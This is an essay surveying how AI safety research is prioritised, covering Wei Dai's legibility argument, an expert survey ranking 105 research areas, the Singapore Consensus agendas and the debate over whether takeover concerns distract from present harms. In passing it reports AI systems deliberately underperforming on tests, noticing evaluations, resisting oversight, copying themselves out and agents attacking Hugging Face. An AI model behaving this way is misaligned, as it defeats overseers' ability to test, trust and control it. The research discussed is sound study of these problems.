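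OpenAI's release of the earlier GPT-6 Astra also complicates the first step. On 1 September the company rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework, the first of its models to receive that rating. Two days later it began giving selected customers access. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cybersecurity abilities.

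OpenAI's decision can be read as deploying despite a known danger, or as waiting until it had restrictions it considered adequate. If the second reading is right, the people who built the restrictions made an earlier release possible, as Dai's second step predicts. But the restrictions did not remove the underlying danger, so leaders may accept much less than a solution.

Three decisions by two companies are too few to estimate g, but they suggest that it varies from problem to problem. OpenAI released a model when it thought it could block the dangerous use, and held one back when the fault affected how the model behaved in ordinary work. Anyone applying Dai's argument would have to ask which kind of problem they are working on and whether the company can wait.

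### Problems that are partly visible

Dai admitted that legibility is a matter of degree, but said he treated it as all or nothing to keep the explanation simple. A commenter replied that if people come to understand a problem gradually, trying to solve it is probably a good way to make it more legible. Another gave the example of research on "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. If defences against them keep failing, policymakers have evidence for being more careful.

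The first team in the model solves a problem that leaders already understand perfectly, so its work cannot teach them anything. In practice, one project may both find new attacks and build a defence against some of them. Leaders could treat the attacks as a reason to wait or the defence as a reason to go ahead, and the project's value depends on which they take more seriously.

A commenter called interstice pointed out that a problem may also be legible to one group and hidden from another, and asked whether people were already acting on Dai's logic. For example, MIRI had switched to public outreach, which could be seen as explaining to everyone else what the safety community already understood. Dai agreed that some people were doing this implicitly, but thought an unstated argument could not persuade researchers working on visible problems to change direction. He also thought MIRI focused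 too much on takeover by misaligned AI, because after a breakthrough in alignment the public would see no further reason to hold AI back, though many other problems would remain.

Another commenter agreed with interstice and thought Buck Shlegeris had made the core argument in a 2023 talk about how he chose what to work on. The commenter suggested that many researchers who study current models might accept Dai's logic but disagree about which problems are hidden. These researchers may think that company executives still do not understand many ordinary technical problems, or that the dangers will become obvious to everyone as AI becomes more capable, so two people could both follow Dai's advice and choose opposite projects.

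Dai anticipated another objection, which he attributed to Christiano. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, addresses the visible problem of making current models behave. But researchers may need its lessons to align later systems whose work people cannot check. Dai replied that he would question how far aligning those later systems depends on solving the current problem, and would ask Christiano whether an even less legible problem would be safer and more valuable to work on.

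### Wentworth's different account of the harm

John Wentworth thought Dai was close to the truth, but he worried mainly that the methods people use on visible problems often make the hidden ones worse. His main example was RLHF. He did not worry much about progress on visible problems making people overconfident.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) argues against relying on the usual engineering method of building something, seeing how it fails and fixing it. People who judge a model's answers systematically overlook some faults, and RLHF favours answers whose faults they overlook. Visible failures become rarer, so developers lose the warnings that would have helped them find the hidden ones.

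This mechanism does not depend on leaders waiting. Suppose the extra team solves the virus problem with a method that hides other faults, and so reduces the outsiders' chance of solving the hidden problem by 2030 from 20 to 10 per cent. Even if leaders never wait, which is the case most favourable to the team, the chance of a good outcome is then 10 per cent with or without the team, so its work no longer brings any benefit.

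Wentworth was suspicious of Dai's mechanism because it resembled a familiar kind of bad argument, that people should not do something plainly good because others will respond badly. Dai asked whether the same suspicion applied to the argument that making AI more capable is harmful. Wentworth thought it applied less, since capabilities research directly builds something dangerous. Dai answered that even then, somebody else has to deploy the AI too early or fail to secure it for harm to occur.

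Dai was right that both arguments depend on what other people do, though Wentworth had claimed only a difference of degree. Wentworth's argument counts against methods that conceal faults and favours those that expose them, while Dai's can count against any successful solution that leaders have been waiting for. A reader who doubts that leaders will wait can therefore reject most of Dai's case and still take Wentworth's seriously.

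### The examples Dai left out and the title he kept

Dai's post contained no example of an illegible problem. He explained that most people would not understand an example or would dismiss it as unreal, which would distract them from an argument that did not depend on the details. A reader answered that giving examples and being dismissed was better than giving none. The critic of the halt assumption, who summarised the post's message as "Navel-gazers think it's essential to navel-gaze," also wanted examples.

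On 9 November Dai published *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, which organises years of his posts and comments into four groups. The first consists of philosophical problems, such as how to make decisions and what moral claims are. The second covers flaws in particular ideas, including utilitarianism and corrigibility (making an AI that lets people correct it). The third is about how AI and human nature may combine badly. For example, AI may give people power that corrupts them, or it may manipulate them unintentionally. The fourth covers strategy, including the tendency of people trying to do good to neglect the risks of their actions.

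The list made the argument easier to test, but it did not satisfy one sceptic who replied to *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. The sceptic divided the problems into two kinds, those that were already legible and compelling and those that people could leave until they had an aligned AI, and could not think of many that had moved from the second kind to the first. If people had discussed a problem for years without anyone clearly explaining how it would lead to catastrophe, the sceptic suggested, perhaps it was "terminally illegible" because it would not cause one. Dai had said that some of his problems had become more legible over time. A history of one of them, showing who had failed to see it and what changed their minds, would have answered the sceptic better than the list did.

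Dai felt some hopelessness about making so many problems clear to the people who mattered. He thought it might be better to help leaders see that there are probably important problems they do not understand, so solving the ones they do understand is not enough to make deployment safe. The idea came out of a discussion with a commenter, WillPetillo, who was worried about how society decides what counts as a real problem. With this approach, nobody would have to explain every problem on the list, but leaders would have to act on a danger they could not identify.

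Raemon, who had also reviewed Critch's scores, wanted a more provocative title for the post. He argued that people tend to remember the point of a title, and that many readers would assume they already knew hidden problems existed. His suggestions included "Working on legible problems shortens timelines without much gain" and "I hope Joe Carlsmith works on illegible problems", the second of which he thought would be fun but probably bad. Dai kept the original title. He found it hard to think of a clear improvement, wanted to point to several implications instead of one, and said he sometimes avoids giving away a conclusion in case people judge it without reading the post.

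The quieter title probably helped readers see the post as offering a new distinction they could use. With Raemon's first suggestion as the title, many of them would have read, before seeing any of the reasoning, that their own work was bringing the danger closer.

### A claim of harm and a claim of lower importance

Christiano called some subproblems less urgent but still wanted people to work on them, and accepted a ratio of about ten researchers to one. The person best suited to a less important problem may be right to choose it. But if work on a problem does harm, no one else should join it, and someone already doing it would help more by taking a job outside the field.

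Dai has also made the milder kind of criticism. He said that Toby Ord's research on the growth of AI did not seem to need a philosopher's training. If Ord was wrong to do it, it was because someone better placed would soon have done it. Ord could accept this criticism and still think that his results were useful.

A researcher cannot answer the claim of harm by pointing to good results, because in Dai's argument a better solution leads companies to deploy sooner. Being sincere or careful doesn't help either, because the harm comes from what company leaders do next. The researcher therefore has to defend a prediction about how those leaders will behave.

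The claim of harm can also change how people treat one another. In the discussion of Dai's list, a commenter proposed that the community openly disapprove of anyone who takes a job at an AI company, even in alignment. Dai said this made sense because alignment researchers at the companies work on legible problems almost by definition. He wanted exceptions for people who could show that they were working on hidden problems or that their work was beneficial, and for those trying to explain hidden problems to their colleagues. This puts the burden of proof on the researcher, which nobody had suggested for people who merely worked on something less important.

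Dai had argued elsewhere that strong criticism almost always offends people, because it implies that its target deserves lower status. Yet most replies to his post were friendly. Moderators featured it, and one reader of the EA Forum copy called work on making crucial problems legible "robustly high value". The angriest reply attacked a related idea, that advancing AI's capabilities is close to the worst thing a person can do. The commenter thought this idea frightened people away from new ideas about alignment, and described researchers who believed it as almost always incompetent at deep learning.

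The person who featured the post asked in a comment for more objections from people who worked on legible problems. Dai noticed that six readers had marked agreement on the EA Forum and none had marked disagreement, and wondered whether this was surprising. Six votes can't show what those researchers thought, and some may have seen no point in arguing with a claim that their work was dangerous.

At least one reader, who had spent time the month before on the risk that AI might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, wrote that they now cared slightly less about protecting against it. In the model, this change is an improvement only if companies would have held back their AI until someone solved the problem.

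Dai was less strict about Carlsmith, whose move to Anthropic had prompted the post. When a commenter suggested that someone could think about illegible problems and then go to Anthropic to explain them to its employees, Dai called it a good point and said he hoped Carlsmith would do more of this kind of work there.

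## A survey that scored 105 research areas, 2025

Dai relied on his own reasoning to decide which problems should come first, as Christiano, Critch and Soares had. Another method is to average ratings from many specialists. In May 2025, six months before Dai's post, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published a survey that used this method.

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical research on making AI reliable and secure into 20 categories and 105 areas, leaving out governance and policy. They invited 515 researchers, many of them first authors of papers used as examples of the areas. Between 21 December 2024 and 4 March 2025, 53 people responded and made 546 assessments, about ten per respondent and five per area.

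*Expert Survey* has "AI Reliability & Security" in its title on the preprint site arXiv, but "AI Safety & Security" in its listing at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The opening page that respondents saw used a third name, "AI Assurance and Reliability". Neither version gives a reason for the change.

### What the experts rated

Respondents chose the categories they knew about and rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The importance statement was that solving the area's core challenges and implementing the solutions would "significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI, defined as the loss of more than 100 lives or an economic impact of more than $10 billion. The tractability statement was that investing about $10 million more over the next two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements"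 on those challenges.

O'Brien and colleagues then calculated

promise = average importance × average tractability

which gives a maximum of 25. They excluded any area with fewer than three ratings on either question. That removed 29 areas, so only 76 of the 105 have a score. Every area under fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and the safety of systems other than language models dropped out. Too few people had rated them, which says nothing about their value. Critch had given accountability one of his two highest scores for helpfulness in 2020.

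These five areas came first, with the number of raters in brackets.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which new abilities will emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing models for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
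| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing models' hacking abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Most of the top-ranked areas are ways to find out what a model can do or is doing. Three of the four areas on the mathematical theory of why deep learning works took the last three places. All six areas on interactions between AI systems ranked in the top 18, which gives some support to Critch's view that the hardest dangers come from many systems acting at once. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 and shared what they learned on a message board are an example of this problem.

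The published list of the fifteen most promising areas was supposed to include only areas that averaged at least 4 on both questions. Exactly fifteen areas in the full results meet that standard, but the list instead contains the fifteen with the highest promise scores. Two of these, ranked 11th and 12th, averaged below 4 on tractability. They took the places of two areas that met the standard, one on communication between AI agents and the other on building AI that can accommodate many people's values.

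### Important areas that need more than $10 million

Some areas scored at least 4 for importance but much lower for tractability. The survey's summary gives their number as eight, but its results table lists nine.

| Area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling access to models and their interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Securing the supply chain for hardware and software | 4.57 | 3.00 |
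| Understanding how language models reason, and the limits of their reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Preventing models from copying themselves elsewhere or leaking their contents | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Protecting models' weights (the numbers they learn in training) and the keys that unlock them | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Running models in isolated, confidential computing environments | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned training data | 4.00 | 3.00 |
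| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 | 3.22 |

The first eight fit the summary's two groups, security engineering and a deep understanding of models. The ninth belongs to neither group because it is a training method, in which weaker AI systems help train stronger ones by breaking hard tasks into easier pieces.

Low tractability here means the experts doubted that $10 million would achieve much in two years. They did not consider the work hopeless, since a rating of 3 means "neutral". O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommended larger programmes lasting two to five years, and suggested that governments were well placed to pay for them.

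Understanding how language models reason appears both here and on the list of the most promising areas, where it ranks 12th. Its perfect importance score of 5 offset its tractability score of 3.5. A small foundation that read only the promise scores might fund this work without realising that the raters doubted how much a small grant could do.

### Where the experts disagreed

An average can also hide disagreement among raters. O'Brien and colleagues measured this disagreement by variance, roughly the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean. If half the raters choose 1 and half choose 5 on a five-point scale, the variance is a little over 4.

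Respondents disagreed most about AI architectures whose safety people can verify, where the variance averaged 2.80 over the two questions. Feature and circuit analysis followed at 2.56, then data-centre security at 2.21, limiting models' ability to do harmful tasks at 2.00, and tamper-proof hardware at 1.95. The rest of the ten areas with the most disagreement were monitoring built into hardware, the foundations of interpretability, the theory of AI agents' incentives, robustness to vague instructions, and chips that compute on encrypted data.

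Feature and circuit analysis is the kind of interpretability research that Amodei described in his essay a month after the survey closed. It came 60th out of 76, with an average importance of 3.43 from seven raters. The only sets of ratings that fit the published average and variance are 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1. Although the average is close to neutral, nobody gave a neutral rating in either set. Most raters agreed that the work was important, and the rest disagreed, some of them strongly.

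By contrast, the experts largely agreed on the value of checking and applying interpretability methods, which came 13th. That fits the change of direction Nanda's team had begun at Google DeepMind. A funder deciding whether to pay for feature and circuit analysis would find the reasons on each side more useful than the average score. The survey collected comments, but the paper discusses only four areas in detail.

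### How firm the order is

Predicting new abilities ranked first in the survey of 53 people, but only four of them rated its tractability and only three rated its importance. All three gave it a 5 for importance. If a fourth person had chosen 4, the area would have scored 4.75 × 4.25, or 20.19, and tied for second place with the deception tests. A rating of 3 would have tied it with hacking tests in fourth.

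The sixth-ranked area is detecting abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured, including cases where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Sixteen people rated it, and it scored 18.59, with the lowest variance in the survey. A funder could reasonably trust that result more than any in the top five, except perhaps the one for monitoring agents, which nine people rated.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that respondents might favour their own research, which they could not check because the survey was anonymous. They had recruited people for their work in particular areas and encouraged them to rate only what they knew, so it is not very surprising that 52 of the 53 found at least one area both important and tractable. But the bias cannot have been uniform. The three people who rated the theory of deep learning presumably chose it because they knew it, yet they gave its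 four areas average importance scores between 2 and 2.67.

The areas are also harder to compare because different people rated different ones. No area had ratings from more than 16 of the 53 respondents, and the promise score does not adjust for strict or generous raters. If people who know about hardware rate more strictly than people who design tests, hardware will rank lower even if both groups would agree about its value.

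The importance scale also has a low ceiling. Respondents rated whether work would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, not how much harm it would prevent, so work that could prevent an accident killing 200 people and work that could prevent human extinction might both earn a 5. Promise scores run from 4.67 to 21.25, so the top area appears to be less than five times as good as the bottom one, but the real difference could be much larger than the scale can record.

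A single score also represents mixed effects poorly, as Raemon had pointed out about Critch's table. One respondent worried that research on predicting new abilities, which ranked first, might also help developers make AI more capable, and wanted the money to go to independent researchers and universities.

### Neglect and the two-year limit

The promise score leaves out neglectedness, the third factor in the standard formula for marginal value. The tractability question partly makes up for this because it was about an additional $10 million, so a rater who knew that an area already had plenty of money could give it a lower score. But the questions included no figures for existing spending, and few researchers know how much money goes to their field as a whole.

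Even so, IAPS's *Expert Survey* summary describes the testing of dangerous capabilities as "undercapitalized relative to risk". The direct evidence for this is thin. Of the 31 respondents who favoured work of this kind, five wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for top talent. The summary also recommends funding "scalable oversight tools". In the survey, scalable oversight is a category whose five areas ranked between 32nd and 69th. IAPS presumably meant tools for monitoring agents, which ranked fourth, but a funder could easily fund the wrong research.

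The two-year limit favours work that produces results quickly. A team can design a new test for hacking ability within two years, while a theory of how models represent knowledge may take ten. Suppose the question had asked about $100 million over ten years, and the eight people who rated eliciting latent knowledge had given it an average tractability of 4.5 instead of 3.25. With all other ratings unchanged, its promise score would have risen from 13.81 to 19.13, moving it from 39th place to joint fifth.

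Other scores probably would have changed too, because a test designed for today's models may be useless in ten years. If tests for deception had fallen from 4.25 to 3.75 on the new question, their score would have dropped to 17.81, below the score for eliciting latent knowledge. So the experts could have reversed the order of the two areas without changing their minds about how important either one is.

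Two years may still be the right period. If very powerful AI arrives in 2027, as Amodei thought possible, research that succeeds in 2035 will be too late. But the limit builds a view about deadlines into the scores, and respondents with other views had to answer within that limit. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that their definitions would disadvantage slow or expensive research, so they listed the nine harder areas separately.

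They also told respondents they would take the results to a broad range of funders. Some money was already going to the leading areas. The foundation Open Philanthropy had awarded $25 million in grants for testing agents on realistic tasks. Until April 2025, it had also accepted proposals for $40 million of research in 21 areas, including whether models can hide dangerous behaviour. These programmes came before the ranking, so they are not evidence of its influence. They also make any influence hard to detect, since a later grant for testing models might continue what funders were already doing.

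### An agenda without a ranking

A few weeks before IAPS published its scores, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss research priorities for AI safety. A committee of eight, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had drafted an agenda based on existing ones and revised it after several rounds of comments. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) divides the field into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It describes research problems under each heading but does not rank them.

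Leaving out a ranking probably made agreement easier, because contributors could accept that a problem belonged on the list without agreeing how many people should work on it. They included Shlegeris, who had just argued for putting about a fifth of safety research into control, and Malo Bourgon of MIRI, the organisation Soares ran when he dismissed most existing plans. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also took part, as did researchers from Chinese universities and laboratories. The contributors were also careful in how they defined alignment. They used it to mean making an AI meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and did not claim that this definition was better than anyone else's.

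But such a list gives little help to anyone with a limited budget. A funder with $10 million can use it to see which kinds of research have wide support, but not to choose among them.

The second meeting, in May 2026, came closer to choosing priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, names three priorities as "critical" after the events of the previous year: preventing and withstanding the growing misuse of AI; making open-weight models safer, which is hard because anyone can download and alter them; and finding tests and safeguards that still work on models that resist oversight. The agenda also adds a fourth main heading, societal resilience, for work that prepares society for failures and misuse.

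The writers based these priorities mainly on timing. They thought, for example, that a major biological attack using AI might be possible within months or years. They did not rank the three priorities, which together draw on work under all four headings, so few researchers would find their field left out.

The 2026 agenda also separates the seriousness of a problem from the need for more research on it. The number of AI-generated images of sexual abuse has greatly increased, but the agenda describes the science of preventing them as comparatively mature. The main difficulty is getting companies to agree on standards and use existing methods. Research in such a field might still rate highly on IAPS's importance scale, because the statement used to measure importance assumed that people would put the solutions into practice.

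Later testing strengthened the case for the survey's sixth-place area, uncovering what models hide. The 2026 agenda reports that when Apollo Research, an outside testing group, examined Claude 4.6, the model's outputs so often mentioned that it was being tested that Apollo could not treat the results as reliable evidence of alignment. The same finding makes ordinary tests for deception less useful. The case for more tests of weapons-related capabilities is harder to judge. By 2026 several developers could no longer rule out a high risk that their models would help people make biological weapons. At that point a better safeguard may be more useful than another test, though the agenda still calls for studies of how much models actually help an attacker.

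### Ranking risks instead of research

Later in 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. IAPS's respondents had no such chance to learn from one another. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November, and 214 people completed them all.

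For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, so even the risk with the fewest raters had more than twice as many as any area in the IAPS survey.

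If companies and governments carry on as they are, the experts expected the most severe harm from the five risks below.

| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
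| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The severity scores are so close that their ranking means very little, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the chances of catastrophe all overlap. The estimated chances may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues noted that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who agree to answer surveys about AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

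The experts also estimated that practical, cost-effective precautions by companies and governments would reduce the chance of catastrophe from competition by about ten percentage points, to 7 per cent, and the chance from concentration of power to 11 per cent. Ranking the risks by the danger that remains would put concentration of power first, while ranking them by how much precautions help would put competition first. Saeri and colleagues warned against reading too much into the larger reductions, because high estimates have further to fall. They did not ask the experts which precautions would work or how tractable each risk was.

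A list of risks also does not convert easily into a list of research projects, so one cannot simply multiply severity from one survey by tractability from the other. Concentration of power ranked fourth for severity, but only one of the 105 areas in the IAPS survey directly concerned it, and that area received too few ratings to be scored. Competition between developers is largely a governance problem, and IAPS had excluded governance.

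The Delphi study shows how much the choice of raters and questions can matter. Relying too heavily on AI ranked 20th for severity, which only people with relevant knowledge rated, but eighth when everyone chose the three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggested that people may find risks outside their own field more striking, or may care about harms that the severity scale did not capture. Either way, the specialists ranked this risk lower than the whole group did, which is evidence against the idea that experts always exaggerate the importance of their own subject.

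Burnham's article *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* brought the study to a wider audience through MIT's business school. The article describes the results accurately, but its title presents a ranking by severity as one by urgency. The experts estimated how much harm each risk might do by 2030, and nobody asked them which risk people should work on first. Saeri and colleagues did call for urgent action, but on AI risks in general.

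*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this difficulty by publishing two rankings. More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society judged projects in AI security by importance and, separately, by cost-effectiveness. A national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI systems came first for importance, and an open collection of security tools and guidance came first for cost-effectiveness. Only two of the six projects that led on cost-effectiveness, sharing information about incidents and developing a framework for managing the risks of agents, also ranked among the ten most important.

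Separate lists let readers decide how to combine the two judgements. A government that can pay for a national strategy might start with the first list, while a small charity would do better with the second. Multiplying the scores would have given both the same advice.

Some of the authors work for companies that sell services the paper recommends, and one of its most cost-effective projects is a set of standards for a kind of security testing that one of those companies provides. The authors disclosed these interests, and the research organisation RAND had independent reviewers look for signs that they had affected the methods or conclusions. Nobody can review the answers of IAPS's 53 respondents in this way because the respondents were anonymous, and some of them may have been rating research for which they hoped to receive the $10 million.

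## Present harms against takeover, and whether one distracts from the other

The IAPS survey could not score research on fairness, accountability or privacy, but many researchers work almost entirely on these topics. They study harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs, and usually call their field AI ethics. People who worry about takeover usually call theirs AI safety. Since 2023 the two groups have argued about whether talk of takeover diverts attention from present harms, and whether the same technical work can help with both problems.

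### The complaint and the answer to it

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) replied that other AI risks were "as important, and are much more urgent". It used "urgent" to mean closer in time, arguing that a person using AI recklessly or maliciously would probably do any harm a rogue AI might do, and much sooner.

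Other critics thought the attention itself did damage. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". An editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes, called alarming stories about existential risk unconstructive. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* said that regulators, the public and other AI researchers might be distracted. It said this could happen because people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it.

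Silva and Oduro (2026) make the complaint in moral terms in *Whose Safety?*. They argue that the accepted scope of AI safety determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts merely as bias, and that harm to Black people has been treated as bias. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a similar point about poorer countries, and notes that misinformation was already a serious problem in Kenya before chatbots existed. Müller and Spielkamp, who make the complaint in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, say that their organisation, AlgorithmWatch, also takes long-term risks seriously, but that both the optimists and the pessimists avoid the question of who is responsible for what AI does.

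People who worry about takeover answer that work on present harms would not prevent it, because an AI could treat every group fairly, never state a falsehood, and still seize control. In an interview quoted by Silva and Oduro, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that once everyone is extinct, all the other issues "cease to even matter". *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues* lists several common retorts. One is that extinction threats are more neglected, since countries already have laws against present harms but few rules for threats of extinction. Another is that preparing for extinction-level threats takes more effort.

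Some of them add that halting the development of more powerful AI would also limit many present harms, while fixing bias would do nothing about takeover. This is partly right, but a halt on new models would leave today's hiring software and face recognition in use. Noema's article claims nearly the opposite, that work on present problems can also reduce distant ones. Its example is AI in nuclear weapons systems, where a flawed and not very intelligent program might kill millions.

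Calling takeover a distraction assumes that it does not deserve the attention it gets. If it does, the two causes are simply competing for attention. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that the relative priority of immediate and distant harms depends partly on how strong the arguments for an AI catastrophe are. Whether attention to takeover reduces attention to present harms is a separate question. News about takeover might make the public worry less about present harms, lead funders and legislators to do less about them, or draw researchers away from studying them, and any of these could happen without the others.

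### How headlines affect the public's worries

The best evidence is about the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about present harms or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

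As one would expect, the headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The table shows the headlines' effect on ratings of present harms. The adjusted p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

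| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
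| Their impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If headlines about extinction distracted people, these changes should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, though only one of those is statistically significant. The May result for impact is negative, but it narrowly misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The fall did not recur in June, when the range calculated from the unadjusted p-value runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The simple average of the May and June results is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, so any distraction of this kind is probably small.

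Participants also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Hoes concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. That is more careful than the study's title, which makes the claim without qualification.

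The experiments are less informative about how people choose between risks. A survey respondent can rate every danger higher, but a voter who writes one letter to a politician has to pick a subject. Participants in the first two experiments did rank the risks, but the article's test of distraction is based on the ratings. Participants also read five headlines once, whereas critics worry about years of coverage. The experiments also don't show how foundations divide their budgets or how university departments choose whom to hire. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether distraction affects funding, expertise and regulation.

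One survey did make people choose, though it was designed for another purpose. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which messages about AI would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person answered fifteen questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages.

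Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle and existential risk came last, though it ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24. In this format one theme can gain only if another loses, so the test cannot show whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about jobs. But it suggests that extinction would be a poor way to get the public's attention.

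The four authors work for advocacy and campaigning organisations, including the Seismic Foundation, and say openly that they want to mobilise the public. They are worried about extinction themselves, but they propose campaigning on everyday concerns to create political demand for measures against AI's risks in general. The counter-complaint applies to this plan, because a campaign about jobs and children may win laws on those subjects and do nothing to prevent takeover. The survey did not ask whether people who responded to a message about jobs would also support rules against takeover.

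Online search data are consistent with the experiments. Searches for "AI extinction" remained extremely rare even after the 2023 statement, and Trippenbach and colleagues found almost no searches for "AI regulation" until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides involving chatbots. Searches for prominent critics of present harms held roughly steady or rose after the burst of publicity about extinction in 2023. When searches for extinction risk rose, those for the Algorithmic Justice League also tended to rise, after adjusting for general interest in AI, while those for copyright fell. Too many other things affected searches that year for these patterns to show cause and effect.

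### Money and laws

Budgets are a better place to look for competition, since a foundation can spend a dollar only once. The early evidence does not show that work on present harms lost funding. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the statement on extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford's annual support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, another critic of the industry, rose by about two-thirds. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

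Foundations take months to prepare a grant, so some of these decisions may date from before the publicity. The grants might also have been larger without it. Nobody has compared what funders did with a good estimate of what they would have done without the publicity, and it is hard to see how anyone could make one.

The evidence from laws and summits is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic dangers, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four risk discussions were about subjects related to extinction. The organisers said other bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation. The House of Lords later warned that fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

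Arvind Narayanan, a well-known sceptic about extinction who had made the distraction argument, later said he had been wrong. He thought that concern about extinction had not distracted either individuals or the coalitions that influence policy from present harms. He also thought the two coalitions had often benefited from each other since the executive order, although they were generally unwilling to work together. His judgement carries some weight because it went against his earlier position, but he offered examples rather than a systematic count.

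Silva and Oduro have a stronger case about AI companies. The companies' safety frameworks set thresholds at which a model becomes too dangerous to release without extra precautions. Most cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but have no threshold for racial discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions. The frameworks influence which tests a company builds, so their omissions matter. But to show distraction, one would also need evidence that the companies would have done more about discrimination if they had worried less about takeover, since they might instead have written no frameworks.

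Some people who worry about extinction now make the opposite complaint, that work on present harms hurts efforts to prevent takeover. They say that American officials who dislike work on bias have come to distrust anything called "safety", which makes them less willing to listen to warnings about takeover. Like much of the original complaint, this is plausible but rests on impressions.

### Where researchers went

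The data on researchers are better. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. They defined safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and put most work on social bias under ethics.

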